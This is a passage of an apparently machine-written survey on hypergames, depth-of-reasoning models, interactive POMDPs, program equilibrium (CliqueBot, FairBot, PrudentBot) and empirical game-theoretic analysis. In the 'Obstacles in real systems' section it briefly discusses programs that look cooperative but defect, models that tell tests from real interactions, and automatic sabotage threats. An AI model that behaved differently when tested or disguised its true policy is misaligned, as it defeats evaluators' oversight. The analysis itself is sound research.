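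At level 2, it matters which player knows that they see different games. Ann can forecast Bob's move better if she knows which game he sees, but she defects either way. Bob defects to protect himself if he knows which game she sees. At level 3, he defects even though he thinks they both see a stag hunt, because he expects her to defect in self-defence.

Two definitions with nearly the same name give different results for this example. For Trencsenyi and colleagues, a hypergame Nash equilibrium has to be an equilibrium in every player's version of the game, so at level 1 only mutual defection qualifies. Kovach and colleagues describe a "hyper-Nash equilibrium" in which each player only has to play their part of some equilibrium of their own version, so Ann defecting while Bob cooperates also qualifies. The second definition seems better for predicting surprises, because players who don't know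 that their versions differ cannot compare them first.

Errors in a player's beliefs about other players' beliefs can do more damage than the table suggests. Sasaki and Kijima (2016), in *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, call an action subjectively rationalisable if it is a best reply, in the player's own version of the game, to what the player expects the others to do. Those expected actions must also be best replies in the versions the player thinks the others see, and so on down the chain of beliefs. Suppose the penalty is real and Ann and Bob both know it, but far down Ann's chain, in what she thinks he thinks she thinks, an imagined player sees a Prisoner's Dilemma. That player defects. The player one level up expects this and also defects, because defection is the best reply to defection in a stag hunt, and the same reasoning repeats at every level up to Ann. A single such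 error at any depth therefore makes defection her only rationalisable action. Without one, she may cooperate, but her beliefs do not require it.

A misperception can also survive repeated play. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, call a hypergame stable if the players have no reason to revise their perceptions after seeing the result. If Ann and Bob both defect in every round, Bob sees the same result he would see in a stag hunt between two cautious players, so he may believe in the penalty forever. But if he cooperates and Ann defects, he has reason to question that belief.

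Kovach and colleagues describe swap learning, a method by Gharesifard and Cortés for revising beliefs after such a surprise. Bob at first thinks Ann ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as mutual cooperation, defecting alone, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. When he sees her leave mutual cooperation to defect alone, he swaps those two outcomes, which gives her ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in larger games, a swap can leave a player with inconsistent beliefs.

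Hypergames add less formally than they seem to, because they can be rewritten as Bayesian games. Sasaki and Kijima showed how to do this for simple hypergames in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (2012) and extended the method to any depth in 2016. An overlooked player becomes a player whose only action is "non-participation", and an overlooked action becomes one with a prohibitively low payoff. The players' views then differ only in payoffs, and each view becomes a type that is certain of everyone else's type. The Bayesian game predicts the same actions as the hypergame, but it may have no common prior. For example, if Bob has overlooked one of Ann's actions, he is certain that she faces a penalty for taking it. He could not be certain of this under a common prior that gave the true situation any chance of occurring.

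The new predictions therefore come from dropping the common prior. Sasaki and Kijima still see reasons to use hypergames. If a player thinks everyone shares their view, we can predict that player's choice by solving one ordinary game, while the Bayesian version has infinitely many types. Hypergames also describe unawareness more naturally, because someone who has never thought of an action can hardly have assigned it a low payoff.

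### How many steps people take

Most people do not follow these chains far in the guessing game, where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In a level-k model, a level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. A level-$k$ player picks $50 \times (2/3)^k$. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, the only equilibrium.

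Rosemarie Nagel ran this experiment in the 1990s. In the first round, her subjects' guesses averaged about 37, with a median of 33 and clusters near 33 and 22, so someone who had worked out the equilibrium and played it would have lost.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player assumes that the others are a mixture of all the types who reason fewer steps. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, and an average of 1.5 fits the data from many games. At that average, 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two and 13 per cent take three. A two-step player believes that 40 per cent of the others guess at random and 60 per cent guess 33. This player expects an average of 40 and picks about 27, compared with 22 in the level-k model. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop their own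 definitions at level 3, partly because people seldom reason further. Researchers now also use guessing games to test language models.

Finite depth of reasoning does not help cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning defects, so only the random players ever cooperate. With an average of 1.5 steps, cooperation makes up 11 per cent of all moves. In the stag hunt, cooperation above level 0 depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is more than 3, a level-1 player does better by cooperating against a random opponent, and every higher level also cooperates. If it is between 2 and 3, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but level 1 and every higher level defect. At exactly 3, level 1 is indifferent.

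### Planning with a model of the other planner

Guessing games last one round, but a robot or a trading program has to act many times and learn as it goes. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this problem for a single agent. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after each observation and plans accordingly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended this to agents that face other agents. In their interactive POMDP, the state also includes a model of the other agent:

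$$IS_{A,0} = S, \qquad IS_{A,l} = S \times M_{B,l-1}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_{B,l-1}$ is the set of possible models of Bob one level below Ann. A model contains Bob's beliefs, what he can do and observe, and what he wants. A level-2 Ann thinks about a level-1 Bob, who thinks about a level-0 Ann, who treats other agents as part of the environment. If there are no other agents, the framework reduces to an ordinary POMDP.

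After each move, Ann updates her beliefs in three steps:

1. For each possible model of Bob, she solves his planning problem to predict his action.
2. She works out how that action and her own would change the world, and gives more weight to the possibilities that fit what she observes.
3. For everything that Bob might have observed, she updates the beliefs inside her model of him.

In symbols, her new probability for a state $s'$ and a model $m'$ is

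$$b'(s',m') \propto \sum_{s,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a_B} \Pr(a_B \mid m)\, T(s' \mid s,a)\, O_A(o_A \mid s',a) \sum_{o_B \to m'} O_B(o_B \mid s',a).$$

Here $a$ is the pair of actions, $T$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and $O_A$ and $O_B$ give the probabilities of each observation. The last sum is over the observations that would change Bob's old model $m$ into $m'$.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Ann might think Bob equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to defect always, with a 10 per cent chance of a slip in either case. If he cooperates in the first round, the probability she assigns to tit-for-tat rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If she also cooperated in that round and he cooperates again in the second, it rises to nearly 0.99.

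This takes a lot of computation because in the first step Ann has to solve Bob's problem, which requires her to solve his model of her problem, and so on. With $M$ possible models at each level, a level-$l$ agent has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, and even one is hard to solve. Planning further ahead also adds computation, because the number of possible histories multiplies at every step. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 histories after ten steps.

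Later methods reduced these computational demands without removing them. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replaced the full set of beliefs with a random sample at each level of nesting. This made beliefs easier to represent but did not make planning ahead easier, so they also considered only a sample of likely observations, which substantially slowed the growth in the number of histories. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) simplified the model of the other agent by assuming that it sees the state of the world directly. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, handled more than a thousand agents in problems where it matters how many agents take an action but not which ones. Their method would be of little use to an agent deciding whether to trust one particular partner.

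### Whether deeper beliefs favour cooperation

No belief about the other player can justify cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a stag hunt such beliefs can support or undermine it. The best case for deeper reasoning comes from repeated games of known length, where backward induction rules out cooperation if both players' rationality is common knowledge.

Suppose Ann and Bob will play two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and Ann assigns probability $p$ to Bob being a program that always plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise he is rational and defects in both rounds. Ann will defect in round two. If she cooperates in round one, she gets 3 + 5 against the program and 0 + 1 against a rational Bob. If she defects, she gets 5 + 1 and 1 + 1. Her doubt about Bob's rationality is therefore enough to make her cooperate in round one if $1 + 7p > 2 + 4p$, or $p > 1/3$.

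With three rounds, Bob's belief about Ann's belief also matters. Let $p = 0.7$. A rational Bob can imitate the program in round one and defect afterwards, earning 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If he defects at once, he reveals that he is rational and earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Ann can foresee this, but she still does best by cooperating in the first two rounds, which earns her 8.9 on average, against 8.8 for her next best plan. So both players cooperate in round one even if Bob is rational. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that in long games even a small chance of facing such a program can sustain cooperation until near the end.

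Bob's higher-order belief helps here, but only because the game repeats and Ann has a reason to think he might be the program. He also uses the belief to exploit her in round two. Deeper nesting mainly improves prediction, and whether that leads to cooperation depends on the game.

### Hypergames for artificial agents

Most work on hypergames for artificial agents is about outwitting an opponent. Around 2000, Russell Vane turned the hypergame into a decision table for a single player, who assigns probabilities to different ways the opponent might see the game. To allow for mistakes, Vane added $g$, the "fear of being outguessed", and scored each strategy as

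$$(1-g) \times \text{expected payoff} + g \times \text{worst-case payoff}.$$

Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate the table with rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The player thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the opponent cannot play scissors, and otherwise expects something close to random play. Paper then has an expected payoff of about 0.25 and a worst case of −1, while random play always averages 0. Paper is therefore better than random play only if $g$, the chance that the opponent has anticipated the player's model of them, is below about 0.2.

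Trencsenyi and colleagues surveyed the literature up to April 2026, finding 380 publications and keeping the 49 in which hypergames affect how agents reason or act. Cybersecurity is the largest field. Typically, a defender sets up decoy machines and plans around an attacker who thinks they are real. Other researchers have applied hypergames to self-driving vehicles with an obstructed view of traffic, to wireless networks, and to games in which players hide their roles. In 33 of the 49 papers the agents interact repeatedly, whereas early hypergame studies mostly analysed a single past decision.

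Few of these systems use the full theory. Nearly half of the surveyed papers are purely theoretical, and 9 of the 15 that the survey classes as practical use simplified models, some of which leave out the nested structure. Only three papers specify how the agent is built. Agents also lack a general language for representing and updating hypergames. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) starts from the problem of agents whose views of a game do not match, and the survey credits Trencsenyi with a logic-based language for describing hypergames and their solutions. So far, the language covers only two-player games in which the players' beliefs do not change.

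## Programs that read each other's code, 1984 to 2026

Source code can supply the visible, binding rules that Howard's metagames need. Each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input, and the two programs then make the moves in the base game. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) points out that in Howard's metagames only one player at a time can respond to the other. Programs that read each other let both players respond without either having to go first.

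Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with its last $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both clean up their towns, each gets 30,000 units, and if both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000. If only one spends on global warming, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. The funds therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both run on open-source AI, perhaps because their donors demand it, each AI can check how the other will decide before it spends anything.

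If the players submit programs $p_1$ and $p_2$, player $i$ gets

$$U_i(p_1,p_2) = u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big),$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff in the base game and $p_1(p_2)$ is the move that $p_1$ makes after reading $p_2$. Every program must eventually stop and make a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player gains by submitting a different program. The players here are the people who choose the programs, and the programs themselves need not reason about payoffs at all.

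### Cooperating only with copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". Later writers call the program CliqueBot.

If Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a single round. The dominance argument no longer applies, because Ann cannot change her move without changing her program, and Bob's move depends on her program. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that an unconditional commitment does not overcome the dilemma, so the condition in the program is essential.

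CliqueBot needs its own source code to compare with its opponent's. The rules of the game can supply it, or the programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) observes that the results are the same either way.

An extra space or comment is enough to make two versions of CliqueBot defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Ann could add a list of other programs to cooperate with to her program, but she would have to judge them all in advance.

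Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who has written much of the recent work on the subject, describes an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Folk theorems for programs and commitments

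Tennenholtz showed that the same device supports many other outcomes. Ann and Bob each submit a program that plays its part in some agreed outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise holds the other player to their minimum. If programs can randomise, the program equilibria of a two-player game include every outcome that gives both players at least their minimum. An outcome that gives a player less is not an equilibrium, because that player could submit a program that guarantees more. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes the parallel with the folk theorem for repeated games. As in Howard's metagames, though, the players do not need to be patient.

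Oesterheld's example is an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the common payoffs, if Ann is the one who cooperates less, she averages 3.8 and Bob 1.8. Bob accepts this because Ann's program defects against any other program he might submit, leaving him with at most 1.

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments in general, such as contracts, company bylaws or code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes such a commitment as a function from the other players' commitments to one's own action. The four researchers also considered a voluntary version, in which players may decline to commit and play the base game as usual.

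### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program would consider what the other program does and ignore how its code is written. It could find out by running the other program, but two programs that run each other never finish unless something breaks the loop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) addresses this problem. The alternative is to prove something about the other program.

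Oesterheld's simplest example is a program that cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Against an exact copy, both halves of the statement mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial. If the copy's code differs only by extra spaces, the proof is only slightly longer.

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study, has a simpler rule that is harder to analyse. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It must prove this from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. If everything provable from these axioms is true, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

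Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists without giving hints. All of them got it wrong at first. Two FairBots do cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved, and the reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

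> If the axioms prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then they prove $P$.

Let $A$ be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and $B$ the statement that Bob's cooperates with Ann's. We write $\Box A$ for "$A$ is provable". Each of the argument's five steps can be carried out in Peano arithmetic.

1. By the definition of FairBot, $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$.
2. Together these give $(\Box A \wedge \Box B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
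3. Anyone who has a proof of "$A$ and $B$" can prove each part, so $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
5. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "$A$ and $B$" as $P$. So "$A$ and $B$" is provable.

Each FairBot's search therefore turns up a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence, $S$: "If $S$ is provable, then $P$ is true." Suppose $S$ had a proof. Then we could prove that $S$ is provable by exhibiting that proof, and combining this with $S$ would give a proof of $P$. So if $S$ is provable, $P$ is provable. The theorem's premise is that if $P$ is provable, it is true. Hence if $S$ is provable, $P$ is true. This is $S$ itself, so we have proved $S$, and since $S$ is provable, $P$ follows.

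The outcome depends on which move the program tries to prove. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same five steps with cooperation and defection swapped, even though the program looks more cooperative than FairBot.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 5, while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

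### A program that exploits unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

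The second test needs a stronger set of axioms. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything and the search would succeed. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so PrudentBot adds its consistency as an axiom for this test.

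The five programs described so far get the following payoffs against each other, with the row program's payoff first:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
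| PrudentBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column. But no program is best against all opponents, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

Researchers disagree about whether a program should exploit unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues compare them to a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to reciprocate by infecting friends. Oesterheld is less sure when the opponent is a person who knows this literature. That person might choose at random from a chain of programs in which the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. The second program would then defect against any program that exploits the first.

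### Limits on the length of proofs

As defined so far, FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs of up to $k$ characters. It implies that two FairBots limited in this way cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. If $k$ is too small, neither finds a proof, so both defect.

The result also requires a proof system that allows abbreviations and in which a number $k$ can be written in roughly $\log k$ symbols, since otherwise statements about long proofs would themselves be too long. Each program's limit must also increase fast enough with the length of the program it is reading. Under these conditions, cooperation extends to any two programs that each cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

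The search is still impractical, because even with an alphabet of ten symbols there are $10^{100}$ texts of 100 characters to check. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs would do instead of running them. Their proofs fill about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of them in about two months.

PrudentBot's second test is harder to adapt, because nobody knows whether a proof that some search of length $k$ fails can itself fit within $k$ characters. Duclaux and colleagues trace this to an open problem about how long a proof of consistency has to be, and calculate their results under both possible answers. They simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds spread. Every population ended in full cooperation under one answer, and 95.9 per cent under the other.

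### Seeing only how similar the other program is

A neural network can hardly take another network of its own size as input. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which Oesterheld and four colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, replaces the source code with a single number. Each player submits a policy $\pi_i$, which turns a perceived difference $d_i$ into a move or a probability of each move. A "diff" function, possibly with some noise, compares the two policies and produces $d_1$ and $d_2$. The payoffs are

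$$V_i(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\pi_1(d_1),\, \pi_2(d_2))\big].$$

Suppose each player's policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the perceived difference between the two policies is no greater than that threshold. Each player perceives the gap between the thresholds plus separate random noise between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If Ann lowers hers by a small amount $x$, she defects with probability $2x$ and Bob defects with probability $x$. In the paper's version of the dilemma, where defecting alone gives a payoff of 4, her average payoff falls from 3 to $3 - x$, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

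With the common payoffs, where defecting alone yields 5, her average becomes $3 + x - 2x^2$, so a small reduction raises it. The highest shared threshold that is still an equilibrium is 2/3, at which each player cooperates two thirds of the time and averages about 2.56. Partial information can thus support partial cooperation, and the amount of cooperation depends on the temptation to defect.

The main theorem is another folk theorem. Any outcome that gives both players more than their minimum is an equilibrium under some diff function. The function needs only two values, one for the intended pair of policies and one for all other pairs, which makes it a form of CliqueBot's test.

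A second theorem narrows the choice of equilibrium. It assumes that the game is symmetric and that defecting brings the same gain whatever the other player does. It also assumes that the diff function treats the players alike, is lowest for copies and is uninformative at high values. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium that is not worse for both players than some other equilibrium gives them equal payoffs. The theorem does not cover the common Prisoner's Dilemma, where the gain from defecting is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

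The paper also tested whether neural networks could learn such equilibria. In its more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, each move is a whole mathematical function, and a player cooperates more the closer its function is to a target. Each player scores −1 under full cooperation and −5 under full defection. The two networks took turns learning the best reply to each other. From random starting points they averaged −5.257 over 26 runs, slightly worse than full defection. The researchers then added an earlier training stage, in which each network learned to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents. With this stage added, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average over all 28 was −2.77. But the networks were cooperating almost fully at the end of the added stage, and they quickly lost some of that cooperation once they began to train against each other.

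Later work has found the same difficulty in getting started. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, let each player choose a number $\theta_i$ and cooperate with a probability that rises with $\theta_i + \gamma\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the other player's number. The coupling $\gamma$ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number. If both start near the midpoint and selfishly adjust their own numbers, they move towards cooperation only if

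$$\gamma > \frac{T+P-R-S}{R+T-P-S},$$

where $T$ is the payoff for defecting alone, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating alone. With the common payoffs the threshold is 3/7. This covers only the first steps. At equal numbers close to full cooperation, $\gamma$ has to be about 2/3 for further cooperation to pay. When neural networks had to learn the coupling as well, they reached high payoffs if it started above the threshold, but not reliably if it started at zero.

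Duclaux and colleagues measured how much information about opponents was needed for full cooperation in their set of eight programs. Each program cooperates if it considers it likely enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency. When the required probability was 50 per cent, full cooperation became possible once signals about the opponents' behaviour removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was. When it was 80 per cent, the signals had to remove 48 per cent of that uncertainty. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

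Language models also react to measures of similarity. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents received a score for how similarly they had behaved on a chosen test, and they began to cooperate as the score rose. The reason similar models cooperate is less clear. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that they may be good at predicting each other, or they may simply have the same goals. If they have the same goals, they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and program equilibrium is not needed to explain their cooperation.

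### Obstacles in real systems

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single round, and answered "no, not yet". *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write programs for these games, but the models themselves are far less transparent than such programs. Oesterheld told Filan that he expects agents usually won't see each other's full source code. Trading firms, for example, have good reason to keep theirs secret. He also wonders which practical programs anyone could prove things about. Filan treats the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs, though neither knows whether Löb's theorem also holds for beliefs.

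Revealing part of a system helps only if that part constrains what the system does. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their programs' moves without changing what the other side sees, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann would replace her cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects, and Bob's program would still cooperate. Testing a model from outside has this weakness whenever the model can tell a test from the real interaction.

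Even full access to a program's code does not show how a player will act if the owner can run something else. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes made after inspection among the problems with program equilibrium. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), two cars at a junction inspect each other's programs and then follow a shared signal. An owner could gain by altering a car so that it misreads the signal, without changing its program. The players therefore have to trust the hardware, the inputs and whoever runs the game, as well as the code.

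As in repeated games, the players may also aim for different equilibria. Suppose Ann submits a program that accepts only the outcome worth 3.8 to her and 1.8 to Bob, and Bob submits one that accepts only the reverse. Neither program is the one the other checks for, so both players get 1. FairBot avoids this in the Prisoner's Dilemma because that game has only one obvious way to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, similar programs would still have to bargain. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about the folk theorems for this reason, and suggests that there may be fewer equilibria to choose from when programs have less information about each other.

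Some of the extra equilibria rest on threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting, but many games allow harsher punishments. Suppose each player had a third move, sabotage, that left both with −10. Ann could submit a program that defects if Bob's program always cooperates, and sabotages otherwise. Bob's best reply is to cooperate and accept 0, less than he would get if neither could read the other's code. A human blackmailer might hesitate to carry out a threat that leaves both sides with −10, but Ann's program would do so automatically, and Bob can verify this by reading its code.

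## Choosing which agent to send into a game, 2006 to 2026

People who submit programs that read each other's code are already playing a deployment game. Most deployed agents cannot read each other's code, so developers have to choose agents by their results. A developer can run each candidate against every other, enter the average payoffs in a matrix, and analyse the matrix as a game in which each move is the choice of an agent, rather than an action the agent takes.

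### Turning simulations into a game

Researchers began doing this around 2000 for auctions and markets that were too complicated to solve on paper. In 2002, William Walsh and colleagues at IBM studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three rules of thumb for them to choose from. *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) presented the approach as a way to connect game theory with simulation, and researchers have continued to call it empirical game-theoretic analysis.

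*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) illustrates the method with three bidders who compete for three goods sold one after another. Each bidder picks a fraction, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and always bids that fraction of the value the next good would add to its holdings. The bidders are interchangeable, so there are only ten distinct combinations of fractions, and the payoffs in the matrix are averages over 10,000 simulations of each. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose 0.3, which earns each an average of 51.5, compared with 22.0 if all choose 0.7.

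Averages from simulations contain sampling error, and a matrix based on too few runs can show equilibria that disappear with more runs. Those extra runs may take a lot of processor time. In one trading competition, a single simulated year took seven hours. Analysts reduced the number of runs they needed by up to half by correcting each result for how lucky the agents had been with customer demand.

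### Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose Ann and Bob each send an agent, either tit-for-tat or always-defect, to play ten rounds of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate throughout and earn 30 each, while two always-defect agents earn 10 each. If tit-for-tat meets always-defect, it earns 0 in the first round and always-defect earns 5. Both then earn 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds, so tit-for-tat finishes with 9 and always-defect with 14.

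| Ann's agent | Bob: tit-for-tat | Bob: always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | **30, 30** | 9, 14 |
| Always-defect | 14, 9 | **10, 10** |

Both matching pairs of agents are equilibria. The base game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the choice of agent is a stag hunt, so Ann has to guess which agent Bob will send. Tit-for-tat is her better choice if the probability that he sends it too is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

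Backward induction has no force here, because neither candidate's behaviour depends on the round number. Now add a candidate that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth:

| Ann's agent | Bob: tit-for-tat | Bob: last-round defector | Bob: always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 27, 32 | 9, 14 |
| Last-round defector | 32, 27 | **28, 28** | 9, 14 |
| Always-defect | 14, 9 | 14, 9 | **10, 10** |

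The last-round defector earns 32 against tit-for-tat, so two tit-for-tat agents are no longer in equilibrium. Two last-round defectors still cooperate for nine rounds and earn 28 each, and neither developer can do better by switching to another of the three candidates.

That equilibrium fails in turn if somebody adds an agent that defects in the last two rounds, because the new agent earns 30 against a last-round defector. In general, two agents that defect in the last $k$ rounds earn $30 - 2k$ each, and an agent that starts defecting one round earlier earns $32 - 2k$ against either. With all eleven agents on the list, from $k = 0$ (tit-for-tat) to $k = 10$ (always-defect), the only equilibrium is for both developers to send always-defect, even if they can randomise.

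So the best equilibrium of the same ten-round game gives each side a payoff of 30, 28 or 10, depending on whether the list has two, three or eleven candidates. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no strong theoretical link between the equilibria of a game restricted to such a list and those of the full game, so confidence has to rest mainly on experiments.

A longer list of strategies does not always bring the analysis closer to the truth. In the ten-round game, a developer who could choose a strategy outside the list would gain 2 at every stage until always-defect was added, and nothing after that. Wellman and colleagues reproduce a game with four strategies in which this possible gain rises from 3 to 4 to 5 as strategies are added, and falls to zero only when the last one is included.

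### Searching for new candidates

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, automated the search. Their algorithm, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), produces candidates by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. It keeps a list of agents for each player and a meta-strategy, which gives the probability of sending each agent on the list. It works as follows:

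1. Start each player's list with one agent that moves at random, and estimate the payoffs.
2. For each player, train a new agent against opponents drawn from the other players' meta-strategies. The opponents do not learn during this training.
3. Add the new agents to the lists.
4. Simulate the pairings that are still missing from the matrix.
5. Compute new meta-strategies from the matrix and return to step 2.

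Several older methods differ only in step 5. If the meta-strategy puts all its weight on the newest agent, each agent trains against the one before it. Equal weights on all agents give fictitious play, a procedure from 1951. Using a Nash equilibrium of the matrix as the meta-strategy gives the double oracle method of 2003, which stops when the best replies are already on the lists.

We can run the double oracle version by hand on the ten-round game. If both lists start with tit-for-tat, the best reply is the agent that defects only in the last round. The best reply to that agent defects in the last two rounds, and so on. After ten additions the lists contain always-defect, and the process stops at the game's only equilibrium.

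If the lists start with a random agent, as in PSRO, the best reply is always-defect. The best reply to that is always-defect again, so the search stops without producing tit-for-tat. The same would happen in a game with an uncertain end and patient players, even though mutual tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium there, so the equilibrium the search finds is not necessarily a good one. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to learn mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs. One remedy, which Wellman and colleagues credit to Wang and Wellman, is to train new agents for something other than their own payoff. This can steer the search towards equilibria with desired qualities.

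Lanctot and colleagues were mainly worried about agents that play well only with the partners they trained with. In one laser-tag game, pairs of independently learning agents scored 30.44 with their training partners but 20.03 with agents from separate, identically designed runs, a loss of 34 per cent. On the largest map, where agents saw less of what was happening, the loss was 72 per cent. A faster approximation of PSRO with ten levels cut these losses to 5.5 and 15 per cent. In an apple-collecting game that required little coordination, changing partners caused almost no loss.

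In a small version of poker, PSRO approached equilibrium faster than a method based on fictitious play, but the other method ended up closer to equilibrium. PSRO was also better at exploiting weak opponents.

Three papers from 2026 further extend the policy-space response oracles (PSRO) algorithm. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* aims to reduce the amount of experience PSRO needs, *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* uses language models to generate policies that people can interpret. Developers also use payoff matrices when they train agents against exploiters, other agents trained to find their weaknesses.

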